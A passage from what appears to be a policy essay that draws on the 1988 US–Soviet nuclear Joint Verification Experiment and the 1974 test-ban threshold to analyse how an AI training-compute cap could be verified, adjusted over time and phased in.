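where R is in metres, t is the time since the explosion in milliseconds and W is the yield in kilotons. After one millisecond, this puts the shock wave from a 150-kiloton explosion 15.1 metres away, and the wave from a 300-kiloton explosion 17.1 metres away. Doubling the yield moves the wave by only two metres. Lamb estimates that an error of one metre in the measured distance would shift the result by about 50 kilotons, so the technicians have to know exactly where both holes run.

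The formula also works only for certain rocks. For a 150-kiloton test, analysts use readings from about 0.5 to 2.7 milliseconds because, in the explosions American scientists had studied, the wave's position during that interval hardly depended on the type of rock. Nearly all of those explosions were in Nevada, and Lamb warns that the wave moves quite differently in some other rocks. He also does not accept supporters' claims to Congress that the method was more "direct" than seismology and free of systematic error, because both methods infer the yield from a signal that has passed through rock.

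The State Department put the error in Nevada at 15 per cent for tests above 50 kilotons. Pound and Kent (1990), in *Yield Determination Uncertainties Using the Strong-Shock Algorithim*, applied the method to forty explosions and found an uncertainty of roughly 26 per cent for yields above 40 kilotons. The method becomes impractical for much smaller tests. At 10 kilotons, the second hole would have to pass within about four metres of the device, close to the limit of what drillers could do. This is probably one reason the 1990 protocol reserved hydrodynamic measurement for tests above 50 kilotons.

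### How each side protected its secrets

Preparing a test typically took eight to ten weeks, and visitors who wanted to check the holes and the cable had to be there for much of that time, when they could learn something just by watching. They also had to examine the outside of the canister that held the device, because a long canister can produce a cylindrical shock wave instead of a spherical one, which would make the cable's yield measurement wrong.

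The most delicate problem was the burst of radio energy, or electromagnetic pulse, that a nuclear explosion gives off. A detailed recording of the pulse would reveal sensitive facts about the weapon's design and how well it had worked. The visitors' cable would inevitably pick up the pulse, and their recorder, CORRTEX, needed its arrival to mark the start of the explosion. American engineers therefore designed the recorder to avoid capturing the sensitive part of the signal. Lamb also suggests that a host could insist on putting the recorder in a metal enclosure that blocks stray signals. The hosts evidently did not rely on trust alone, since a list of papers from the experiment at the National Archives includes a memo on "JVE Intrusiveness Issues" and an evaluation of an "Anti-Intrusion Device".

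The governments' agreement on the arrangements ran to 105 single-spaced pages, including its annex. It let each side put cables in both the hole with the device and the second hole, which was more intrusive than the routine monitoring the Americans had in mind. American officials had already decided that they could accept Soviet visitors in Nevada. They also accepted limits on the size of canisters, which restricted how they could set up their own tests.

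### Two explosions

In January 1988, twenty experts from each country visited the other's test site. Workers in Nevada raised the Soviet flag and bundled cable only as a demonstration for the guests. The Americans then shipped their equipment to the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The James Martin Center's *JVE at Nevada Test Site* shows Air Force crews loading a transport plane with 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment, and an 11-ton container for the recorder. According to the center's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, someone nearby reportedly asked, "Is this war?" when the giant American aircraft landed at Semipalatinsk.

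The two countries then exchanged the long-delayed calibration data in late June, covering five earlier large tests from each. The American test, Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet test took place on 14 September at Shagan River, part of the Semipalatinsk site. The two governments had agreed that both tests should have yields between 100 and 150 kilotons.

They were still keeping the official measurements secret three years later, as Sykes (1991) complained in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*. The public figures come from press reports and outside seismologists. Lamb summarised the reports on Kearsarge, and Sykes quoted the New York Times on Shagan. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) also estimated the Soviet test's yield from seismic data in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*.

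| Test | Source of the figure | Yield in kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Kearsarge | Expected beforehand | About 140 |
| Kearsarge | American hydrodynamic readings | Just over 150 and just over 160 |
| Kearsarge | American seismic network | About 140 |
| Shagan | American hydrodynamic reading | 115 |
| Shagan | Soviet hydrodynamic reading | 122 |
| Shagan | Sykes and Ekstrom, from ground waves | 113 |

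The three Shagan figures lie within 8 per cent of each other. Sykes and Ekstrom published after the newspaper, so their estimate was not blind, but they used calibration curves they had derived before the test. The agreement is less close than the single figure suggests, because surface waves alone gave as much as 145 kilotons.

The American method did worse at Kearsarge, the test in Nevada. Lamb calculates that if the true yield was 140 kilotons and the method was as accurate in Nevada as the State Department claimed, two readings that high would occur about once in 300 times. Either the explosion was larger than planned or the method was less accurate than claimed, and the Department of Energy reportedly ordered a chemical analysis to find out which. The United States might well have added a Soviet test with the same two readings to its list of "likely" violations.

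The experiment did not show that hydrodynamic measurement was clearly better, and if anything it strengthened the case for seismic measurement. Sykes concluded that seismologists could estimate the yields of large explosions at Shagan River at least as well as CORRTEX could, and often better, without sending anyone there. But two explosions are a small sample, and the press reports may not have been exact.

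### What it settled

The experiment tested whether visitors could measure an announced explosion at a known place with the host's help. The visitors did not have to find a test or work out whether an unexplained tremor was an earthquake. As far as anyone has reported, neither host tried to fool the other's instruments. Lamb thought scientists still needed to study whether a hostile host could confuse the CORRTEX readings.

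Within those limits, the experiment succeeded. American and Soviet negotiators had already written hydrodynamic measurement into the companion treaty of 1976, for large groups of peaceful explosions, but that treaty was not yet in force. In 1988 the two sides learned how many people the measurement took, which equipment caused trouble and how close visitors could come without causing a security crisis. In June 1990, 21 months after the second test, the governments agreed on the new protocols, which allowed both methods. The Senate consented unanimously on 25 September.

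The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the experiment with making ratification possible. Van der Vink and Paine think the long delay in ratification had more to do with disagreement inside the American government about whether to limit testing at all than with any real doubt about measurement. Both accounts can be right. Even if seismologists could already measure Soviet tests well enough, the administration had publicly said they couldn't, and the experiment gave it a way to drop that claim.

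The timing also helped, because Gorbachev had been in power for three years and wanted further limits on testing, and a private American project already had seismometers running near the Soviet test site. Under another Soviet leader, the CORRTEX equipment would probably have stayed in Nevada. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team there, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, rather than the measurement procedures.

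Those friendships outlasted the official thaw between the two governments. Both governments sent delegations to Nevada for the 25th anniversary in 2013, but neither marked the 30th in 2018, and the scientists exchanged letters instead.

### Has anyone tried this with AI?

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) cite the experiment in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* as a case of rivals working together on verification despite the Cold War. They compare several areas in which American and Chinese researchers might cooperate and judge verification one of the less difficult. A method for confirming how much compute a developer used probably won't help anyone build a better model. Joint work on testing models for dangerous abilities is harder, since the tests can involve weapons and other sensitive subjects.

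They also note that American researchers publish on AI safety with Chinese co-authors more often than with co-authors from any other country. The American and Soviet weapons laboratories did not regularly publish together before 1988. But academics who write papers together rarely run guarded data centres, so this may help less than it seems to.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) cites the Joint Verification Experiment as a model for AI researchers. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, so it has an interest in the answer. It is developing a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips that records network traffic and repeats some of the computation to check it. Lucid Computing, a start-up described in the same essay, has fitted instruments to servers in a research cluster, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat them, a test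 that the 1988 experiment lacked. That team controls the test plan and publishes both the failures and the successes.

Neither pilot is a trial between rivals, and Amodo describes none. An American–Chinese trial on real data centres would apparently be the first.

Researchers from both countries have at least begun to write about verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could verify. They discuss how to do verification research that both would trust, and say the available methods still need testing. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants Washington to use its official AI talks with Beijing to prepare verification measures. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that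 worries over access and security could easily upset those talks.

### What an AI trial could look like

Suppose the United States and China each set aside a data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents and no connection to the internet. The host trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens of public text. By the usual formula, this takes

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2.4 × 10^12) ≈ 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP

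or about three days at 40 per cent of the chips' rated speed. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimate of training costs, this run would cost about $100,000. Developers have already released many models trained with more than ten times as much compute, so nobody would gain a dangerous model from it.

Both sides would agree on the training program beforehand, so they would know how many operations each step takes. The host would secretly choose the number of steps, perhaps from a range that gives a total between 5 × 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. It would then give the visitors a hash of that number combined with a long random code. The hash would keep the number hidden but let the visitors detect any later change to it. The visitors would watch the run with their own instruments and submit an estimate from each one. Then the host would reveal the number, and both sides could compare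 the estimates with the logged total.

That would already be a better test than the one in 1988, when nobody had an independent figure to compare with. To guard against a false log, the two sides could revive an idea Moscow suggested in 1987. In some of the runs, the visitors would bring the training program and choose the number of steps. The host's experts could then practise estimating the total, while the visitors, who would already know it, checked the accuracy of their instruments.

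The other great advantage is repetition. If an instrument is good to a factor of 2 and its errors are random, two measurements would reveal any systematic error only to within a factor of

2^(1/√2) ≈ 1.6

whereas twenty would reveal it to within

2^(1/√20) ≈ 1.17

Twenty runs at each site would cost about $4 million in computing. If the two sides disagreed about a run, they could repeat it.

They could also practise cheating. Before each of another twenty runs, the host could toss a coin and, on heads, secretly use 30 per cent more compute than it declared, disguising the extra training as ordinary use of a finished model. The visitors would then have to say which declarations were false. Someone guessing would get at least 15 of the 20 right only about 2 per cent of the time, so a score that high would be good evidence that the instruments worked. Lucid's hired attackers are useful for the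 same reason, but a rival government would probably try harder.

A successful trial would show that visitors can measure a declared run on those machines. If they also succeeded in the cheating rounds, it would show that they can catch some kinds of undeclared training in the same building. It would not show whether they could detect training in a data centre that the host had not disclosed. A site built for the trial would also be simpler than a commercial one, where thousands of customers may be running different jobs.

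Calibration would be another difficulty. Instruments tuned on Nvidia chips might give wrong readings on Chinese ones, much as the American formula from Nevada gave wrong yields for explosions in Kazakhstan. That is a good reason to hold the trial in both countries, using the chips each actually relies on. The 1988 trial could improve estimates of tests from decades earlier as well as later ones because the rock under Kazakhstan stays the same. Chips and training methods change, so an AI trial would need repeating every year or two.

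Negotiators should also agree in advance on how much accuracy they need. Lamb worried that Washington had chosen a factor of 1.3 simply because CORRTEX seemed able to achieve it, and that the public would come to see that accuracy as the minimum for every later treaty. If an AI trial measured compute to within 5 per cent, opponents of an agreement could insist on that accuracy even where an error of 30 per cent would do little harm.

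### Weights, code and chips

Visitors to a nuclear test could learn its yield without learning how to build the weapon. A developer has more to lose, because anyone who copies a model's parameters, also called its weights, has the whole model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. How much each instrument could leak depends on what it records:

| Instrument | What it could give away | Possible precaution |
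|---|---|---|
| Power meter | The timing of each training step, and so hints about the method | Limit how often it takes a reading |
| Network tap | Parameters and data passing between machines | Let only hashes leave the building |
| Log kept by the chip | How the chip's security works, including its weaknesses | Use a separate device that works with any chip |
| Repeating part of the training | Code, data and parameters | Use a public model, or a sealed room that both sides control |

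The Open Skies Treaty is a precedent for limiting what a power meter can record. Under the treaty, as Bucknall and colleagues explain, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. A meter that reported total electricity use once an hour would reveal much less than one that took a thousand readings a second. It would also make cheating easier to hide, so the two sides would have to find out in the trial how coarse the readings could be and still expose cheating.

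Using an unimportant model and public code removes most of the danger from the trial itself, but it doesn't show whether the precautions would protect a valuable model later. To test this, the host could hide a worthless secret, such as a long random number, among the parameters and challenge the visitors to recover it from everything their instruments had collected. If they succeeded, the host would have lost nothing and both sides would know that the design was unsafe. Nobody could have run the equivalent test at Semipalatinsk without risking a real weapon secret.

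Cryptography might eventually reduce the need for trust. Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on private data and prove that the result is correct without showing the data. In China, Dong makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* for records that reveal nothing about a model's parameters. War on the Rocks suggests chips that could provide evidence of how their owner had used them. Such proofs can show that a declared computation took place, but not that other chips were idle, and they usually take far more computation than the work they cover, so a trial would still need meters and people.

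The building is also sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues point out that inspectors who come to count chips may notice how the owner protects the chips and learn about weaknesses in the hardware. A site set up for the trial would avoid exposing a working data centre, as long as its locks, guards and network differed from those used elsewhere. Under a real agreement, though, inspectors would eventually have to enter the working sites.

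Each side would also have reason to fear the other's equipment. A visitor's network tap might contain a hidden transmitter, and a jointly designed tool might contain what Bucknall and colleagues call a "verification backdoor", which would let its maker fake compliance. They suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. For hardware, the visitors could bring two copies of each instrument. The host would pick one of each pair at random to take apart and let the visitors install the other.

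## Should the number be fixed or open to change?

Nixon and Brezhnev set the limit on underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons in 1974, and the two governments never changed it. A compute cap fixed at 10^24 FLOP would probably stop restricting much within a few years, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of operations.

### Why 150 kilotons could stay fixed

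A 150-kiloton explosion was no more destructive in 1990 than in 1974, so the limit did not need regular updating. The two governments could still have reopened the number under Article V of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, which allowed them to consult before the end of each five-year term and propose amendments.

The 1990 protocol made it easier to change the inspection rules than the limit. It set up a joint commission where the two sides could agree on new verification procedures, for instance to use better technology, without amending the treaty. A new yield limit would still have needed an amendment.

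The protocol scheduled one change to its measurement rules. For the first five years, if a country conducted fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in a year, the other side could take hydrodynamic measurements of two of that country's largest tests at or below 50 kilotons. From the sixth year, the other side could measure only one such test a year, and only if the country conducted none above 50 kilotons that year.

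### How quickly a compute figure ages

Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate of how quickly training methods improve in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected more than 200 results from models of 2012–2023 on standard samples of text, then estimated how much compute a developer needed each year to predict the text equally well. The requirement halved about every eight months, which is a yearly factor of

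2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

or roughly three. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of about two to six, also from a 2024 study, so it may not be independent support.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the results of many different tests on a single scale of ability, instead of using text prediction. It looks for models that match an earlier model's ability with less compute, and for gains in ability at the same compute. It estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about six a year, with wide uncertainty. This rate is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

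The Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses the threefold figure but believes the recent trend is much faster. In December 2025 one of its researchers reportedly put "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly developers can match an existing model with less compute, at 16 to 60 times a year. That is a rough figure, and catching up is easier than getting ahead, partly because a developer can train a new model on an existing one's output. But catch-up progress matters a great deal for a cap set below models that already exist. At 16 times a year, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model within a 10^24 cap after

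log(100) / log(16) ≈ 1.7 years

compared with more than four years at the threefold rate.

The table shows the effective compute of a legal 10^24 FLOP run, measured by the methods available when the cap began.

| Yearly improvement | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 3 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
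| 6 times | 6 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^27 |

Only about two publicly available models had used more than 10^26 FLOP by April 2025. At the threefold rate, a cap that began that year would by 2030 allow models as capable as almost any that existed when the cap began, and at the sixfold rate it would allow much more capable ones.

Training also gets cheaper as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Combined with methods that improve threefold each year, that cuts the cost of a given ability by a factor of 3.9 a year, or by a factor of about 900 over five years. A model that costs $1 million to train when the cap begins would cost about $1,100 five years later.

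### Would a cap slow this down?

All these estimates come from years when developers were free to make training runs as large as they could afford. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the benefit of better methods depends heavily on the size of the run. The table gives the paper's ten-year figures as yearly rates.

| Estimate | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
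| Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate | 22,000 times | 2.7 times |
| Large runs, from the new analysis | 3,360 times | 2.3 times |
| Very small runs, of about 10^16 FLOP | 20 times | 1.35 times |

Replacing an older type of model, the LSTM, with the transformer accounts for about 72 per cent of the gain for large runs on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of roughly 350. Scher and colleagues cite a factor of only seven for the transformer, which shows how much these estimates depend on the method and the size of the run.

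If the transformer's advantage grows with scale, developers benefited more from it each time they trained a larger model, even when nobody had invented anything better. A cap would end these extra gains, so efficiency would probably improve more slowly than it has. The figure for very small runs doesn't show how much more slowly, because those runs are a hundred million times smaller than the proposed cap.

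The same finding makes an average rate a poor guide to any particular year. Developers might improve their methods only slightly for several years and then discover something as important as the transformer. MIRI's proposed research restrictions might slow progress, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* warns that AI systems might soon do much of this research themselves, which would speed it up.

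MIRI suggests that if a halt stopped most progress in algorithms and data, scaling laws might predict more reliably what a given amount of compute can produce. Governments might then find they could safely keep the cap where it is, or even raise it. But they would have to choose the initial number without that evidence.

### A cap has to fall, but a reporting threshold may have to rise

A government has to lower its cap as methods improve if it wants to keep legal models below a fixed level of danger. If the aim is to watch only the leading developers, a regulator has to raise its threshold as more companies train large models.

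Suppose the government's cap and the regulator's threshold both started at 10^25 FLOP in 2025. If methods improved threefold each year, the government would have to lower its cap to about 3.7 × 10^23 by 2028. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the training compute of the largest models at about five times a year. If that continued, the regulator would have to raise its threshold to 1.25 × 10^27 by 2028 to keep up with those models. By then, the threshold would be more than 3,000 times the cap.

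The EU's threshold is closer to the second kind. The AI Act applies its strictest duties to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. But a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP will soon cover far more than the 10 to 20 leading models that Erben and colleagues want it to cover.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, estimates how many models a training-compute threshold would cover. Kumar and Manning projected the world's total AI computing, which they expected to grow about 4.1 times a year. They assumed that developers would use 40 per cent of it to train models for public release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They divided this among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017–23. In 2023, for example, about 90 per cent of training compute went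 to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, up from about 30 in April 2025, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26 FLOP. Both are 90 per cent confidence intervals. The paper also forecasts that the number of new models above each threshold will grow every year.

The forecast could be too low or too high. It probably misses some models, because its database includes only notable ones, such as those that are widely cited or expensive. But it may also count models that the EU's rules would not cover, such as those offered only in China. It also assumes that developers keep putting more compute into their largest models, whereas OpenAI probably used less to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

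Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves automatically, staying at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which is close to what Erben and colleagues want. But developers often keep their training compute secret, so a company might not know whether its next model would exceed the threshold. A rival could also move the threshold at any time by training a larger model.

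A cap could not work if it rose with the largest training run, because a developer that broke it would raise the limit for everyone else.

Raising a reporting threshold also has a drawback, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when other companies train better ones. If the Commission raised its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, it would have fewer models to examine, but it would need another way to find dangerous ones below that level.

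### Who could change the number?

The table compares how governments could change the figure under the 1974 treaty, the two existing laws and the two draft treaties.

| Rule | Who changes the figure | Who can block a change |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 treaty | Both governments, by amendment | Either government |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, by delegated act | The European Parliament or the Council |
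| California's SB 53 | The state legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | The legislature, or the governor by veto |
| Miotti's draft | A yearly conference, and later an international agency | The draft sets no voting rule |
| MIRI's draft | The inspectorate's director-general for 30 days, then the United States and China together | The United States or China |

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission raise or lower the 10^25 threshold in response to changes in technology. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, which changes part of a law without the full legislative process. Once it adopts a new figure, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three.

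California's procedure is slower. Starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The European and Californian figures appear to be the ones lawmakers originally chose, though it is unclear whether any government changed a compute threshold in 2026.

Miotti states that the thresholds will have to be lowered over time. His treaty's yearly review conferences would begin a year after it entered into force. The treaty would make a new agency responsible for adjusting the thresholds, but states would promise only to negotiate in good faith to create that agency. In the meantime, the conference would have no rule for what happens when the parties disagree. The agency could eventually lift the prohibition if it had compelling evidence that it could build and use human-level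 AI and superintelligence safely.

Scher and colleagues would allow much faster changes. If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general could immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, and the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. At first, the council's only members would be the United States and China, and each would have a veto.

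Inspectors could test models trained within the limits to find out when a change is needed. If a 5 × 10^23 FLOP model were more capable than they expected, they would have a reason to propose a lower cap. Test results would be better evidence than an average rate of progress, though inspectors would get them only after someone had trained the model.

The draft has no rule on whether the director-general could impose the same emergency change again on day 31. It also has no specific rule for a training run that starts legally but exceeds a new, lower cap before it finishes. A developer using 1,000 H100 chips would need about a month to reach 10^24 FLOP, so an emergency change could easily take effect during a run.

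### Who benefits from a deadlock?

A disagreement about the number in the 1974 treaty left the restriction as strong as before, but a fixed compute cap gets weaker as training methods improve. A government that wanted to train more capable models could refuse to lower the cap and wait for better methods, without having to persuade its rival to raise it.

Suppose a laboratory finds a method that cuts the compute needed for a given ability tenfold, and the director-general lowers the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP the same day. If the United States or China refuses to approve the change, the cap goes back to 10^24 after 30 days, even though the laboratory still has its method.

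MIRI's draft has a partial safeguard, because American and Chinese inspectors must both approve every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If either government thought the cap had become too high, it could lower the limit in practice without the other's agreement, for example by having its inspectors refuse every run above 10^23 FLOP. This would prevent dangerous runs during a deadlock, but it could also turn each approval into a political dispute. It would not help with runs below 10^22 FLOP, which need no approval.

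Scher and colleagues argue that requiring both powers to agree to any change protects the cap from short-term pressure to relax it. This concern is serious, since companies that want to train larger models will lobby any official who can change the number. A regulator with too many models to examine might also raise the threshold to reduce its workload. But fixing the number only stops people from raising the cap, and developers can get much the same result as a higher cap by improving their methods.

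Governments may also object to limits they never ratified. Under MIRI's draft, states outside the Executive Council could recommend amendments, but the United States and China could ignore their recommendations. A state that disliked a new threshold could leave only by giving a year's notice and surrendering or disabling its larger chip clusters. Some parliaments would probably refuse to ratify the treaty on those terms.

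The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows that states will sometimes accept such an arrangement. Its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and developing countries, and the new limits bind every party without another ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. An AI treaty could similarly let the parties adjust its FLOP figures by vote but require ratification for wholly new restrictions. Getting the United States or China to accept being outvoted would be harder, because they would see the cap as a matter of national security.

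### A schedule set in advance

Governments could avoid some of these problems by ratifying a schedule instead of a single number. The cap might start at 10^24 FLOP and fall by two-thirds each year unless the United States and China agreed to stop or slow the reduction. If they deadlocked, the cap would keep falling. Developers would know the limit several years ahead, and legislators would have approved every figure on the schedule.

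The rate of reduction is hard to choose. Over three years, a twofold yearly improvement in methods compounds to a factor of 8 and a sixfold one to 216, so lowering the cap threefold each year could be far too strict or far too loose. If research restrictions worked well, the schedule would prohibit harmless models, and one country might refuse to slow the reduction because the other had more to lose from keeping to the schedule. Inspectors would still need an emergency power in case methods improved faster than the schedule assumed.

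No schedule of reductions could continue for long. After five years of annual threefold reductions, the cap would be about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, below the level at which MIRI would start monitoring. With sixfold reductions, it would be about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 chip running at full rated speed could reach in a day and a half.

MIRI's inspectorate could lower the permitted size of unmonitored clusters at the same time, for example from 16 H100 chips to 8. If methods improved threefold a year, that would offset only

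log(2) / log(3) ≈ 0.63 years

of progress, or less than eight months.

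## What happens between agreeing a limit and applying it?

After Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty on 3 July 1974, either country could still legally test above 150 kilotons for almost 21 months. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Nixon publicly announced the start date of 31 March 1976. The weapons laboratories therefore knew how long they had. Under an AI agreement with a similar gap, developers would know how long they had to finish their largest training runs.

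### Why the limit waited until 1976

The delay mainly gave the United States time to finish testing. In his June 1974 memorandum, Kissinger set 1 January 1976 as the earliest acceptable date, but the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted 1 July. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told Nixon that the laboratories could complete three warheads by then.

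The weapons agencies would also have accepted exceptions. In June 1974 the Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission suggested a temporary quota of five tests a year above the threshold. At the meeting, Schlesinger gave a smaller example of one test a year for three years. Kissinger objected that the agreement would be essentially meaningless while a quota lasted.

Kissinger and Gromyko bargained in Moscow over when the limit would take effect, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Gromyko first proposed 1 January 1976. Kissinger called that impossible and suggested 27 May. Gromyko then offered 1 March, Kissinger countered with 15 April, and they settled on 31 March.

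The United States and the Soviet Union also had no agreement yet on peaceful nuclear explosions. In another State Department record, Gromyko worried that a delay in reaching one would leave the Soviet Union unable to carry out such explosions. The talks took 18 months and finished in early April 1976, a few days after the limit was due to start, according to the Ford Library paper. The wait for this second agreement explains why ratification was late, but the American testing schedule better explains the start date.

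### Was there a rush?

*United States Nuclear Tests*, the official American list, doesn't show exactly how many tests exceeded 150 kilotons. For many tests it gives only a yield range, such as 20 to 200 kilotons, so a 160-kiloton test can be listed with the same range as a 30-kiloton one.

The two former negotiators' counts give a rough estimate of how many such tests took place from January 1974 until the limit began in March 1976. Timerbaev counts seven American tests in 1969–73. One was Cannikin, in 1971, so at most six took place in 1972 and 1973. Ifft's count, without Cannikin, gives 12 from the start of 1972 until the limit began. If both counts are right, the United States conducted between six and 12 from January 1974 onward. The same method gives at least six for the Soviet Union.

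| | Yearly rate, 1969–73 | Tests, January 1974 to March 1976 | Yearly rate in that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.4 | 6 to 12 | 2.7 to 5.3 |
| Soviet Union | 3.6 | At least 6 | At least 2.7 |

These figures include the six months before the signing. The American total is probably nearer 12, because Timerbaev's seven also include tests from 1969 and 1970, such as Milrow, an explosion of about a megaton in Alaska. Even the low figure would mean the American rate had almost doubled.

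The minutes show that this was deliberate. When Nixon said the United States could accelerate its testing, Schlesinger replied that it planned to, and that the Atomic Energy Commission would emphasise yields above the threshold. The United States was still conducting a series of high-yield tests in March 1976. Those tests would have come after the deadline in Gromyko's opening offer.

The laboratories were therefore rushing through work they had already largely planned. Some of these tests would probably have happened later without a treaty, so not all of the increase was extra testing. The published minutes omit the names of the three warheads, but the 335-kiloton W78, which entered production in 1979, is a likely candidate. Schlesinger also said the country would not be severely damaged even if it stopped testing entirely, which suggests some of the "essential" tests were mainly precautionary.

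Evidence of a Soviet rush is weaker. Atomic Archive's *Soviet Union's Nuclear Tests* gives totals for five-year periods, including peaceful explosions:

| Years | Tests | Total yield | Average yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–70 | 87 | 6,727 kilotons | 77 kilotons |
| 1971–75 | 104 | 21,212 kilotons | 204 kilotons |
| 1976–80 | 131 | 4,792 kilotons | 37 kilotons |

The average yield rose sharply before the limit and then collapsed. But the largest Soviet underground test, of about 4.2 megatons, took place in September 1973, according to Khalturin and colleagues. That was months before the two governments agreed to pursue a threshold, so the deadline can't explain it. (The Atomic Archive list also gives a maximum of 880 kilotons for 1981–85. This is almost certainly an error, since even the American officials who accused Moscow of cheating claimed nothing close to it.)

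*Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions at Novaya Zemlya, 1964-1976* (Sykes and Wiggins, 1986) estimates the yields of 15 tests at the Arctic site. Six were near 500 kilotons, and several of those seemed to be tests of warheads for major strategic weapons. The tests look more like part of a long development programme than a last-minute rush, though the programme may have sped up towards the end.

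American officials expected the Soviet Union to rush to test before the limit took effect. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reminded Nixon that the Soviets had accelerated their testing before the 1963 treaty took effect, though most of that surge came in 1961 and 1962, before the treaty existed. In June 1974, William Colby, the CIA director, saw no sign of acceleration. Moorer could still use the fear of a Soviet rush to argue that the United States needed time to finish its own tests.

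### Observing a limit that was not in force

By 31 March 1976 the two governments had signed the treaty, but neither had ratified it. In its *Notice to the Press* (1976), the White House said that it expected neither side to test above 150 kilotons during the several weeks needed to finish the talks on peaceful explosions, and that the United States had no plans for such tests "for the immediate future". According to the FAS history, each government announced later that year that it would observe the limit until ratification. Both did so for more than 14 years.

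The American government had started preparing before the deadline. In the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 319* (1976), dated 2 March, President Ford approved the next round of tests and asked for procedures to make later devices designed for 150 kilotons less likely to exceed the limit.

The two governments observed the limit provisionally, which stopped the large tests before the Senate had approved the treaty. But until 1988 neither government received the calibration data due under the treaty, and either could have withdrawn its announcement without the six months' notice that the treaty required.

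### Models that already exist

MIRI's proposed agreement would allow continued use of models created before it, with further training capped at 10^23 FLOP. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the treaty version from If Anyone Builds It, sets the dividing line at the day the treaty enters into force. Countries would then have 120 days to register their larger chip clusters and move them to declared facilities.

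The Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagined its agreement taking effect roughly one to two years after it published its thresholds. It justified leaving current models in use by saying it believed they were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. But the rule would also leave in use every model that developers finish before the agreement takes effect, and nobody can yet judge whether those models will be dangerous in that sense.

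The European Union's transition has much lower stakes. Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act. A company that released a model just before the first date gained two years to complete the paperwork and assessments. That might have justified bringing a release forward by a few weeks, but hardly paying for an enormous extra training run. Under a cap, a developer that missed the deadline could never legally train the model.

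### Why a deadline rewards haste

The nuclear limit took effect 21 months after it was agreed. In that time, a developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 per cent of their rated speed could perform about 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 2,000 times MIRI's cap. Even a year's notice would allow a run of more than 10^27 FLOP.

The cap would also make a large model more valuable if it was finished before the cap took effect. Companies usually have to replace their best model within a year or so because competitors train better ones. If competitors could no longer train above 10^24 FLOP, a model trained with 10^26 might stay ahead for about four years, assuming that training methods become three times as efficient each year. Companies would therefore want to own one of the last large models, and governments would want their countries' companies to have one.

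A developer also wouldn't need to finish a training run before the limit took effect, because it could stop on the last day and keep the latest saved copy of the model. A weapons laboratory that missed the 1976 deadline had no partial result to keep, because an unexploded device produces no test data.

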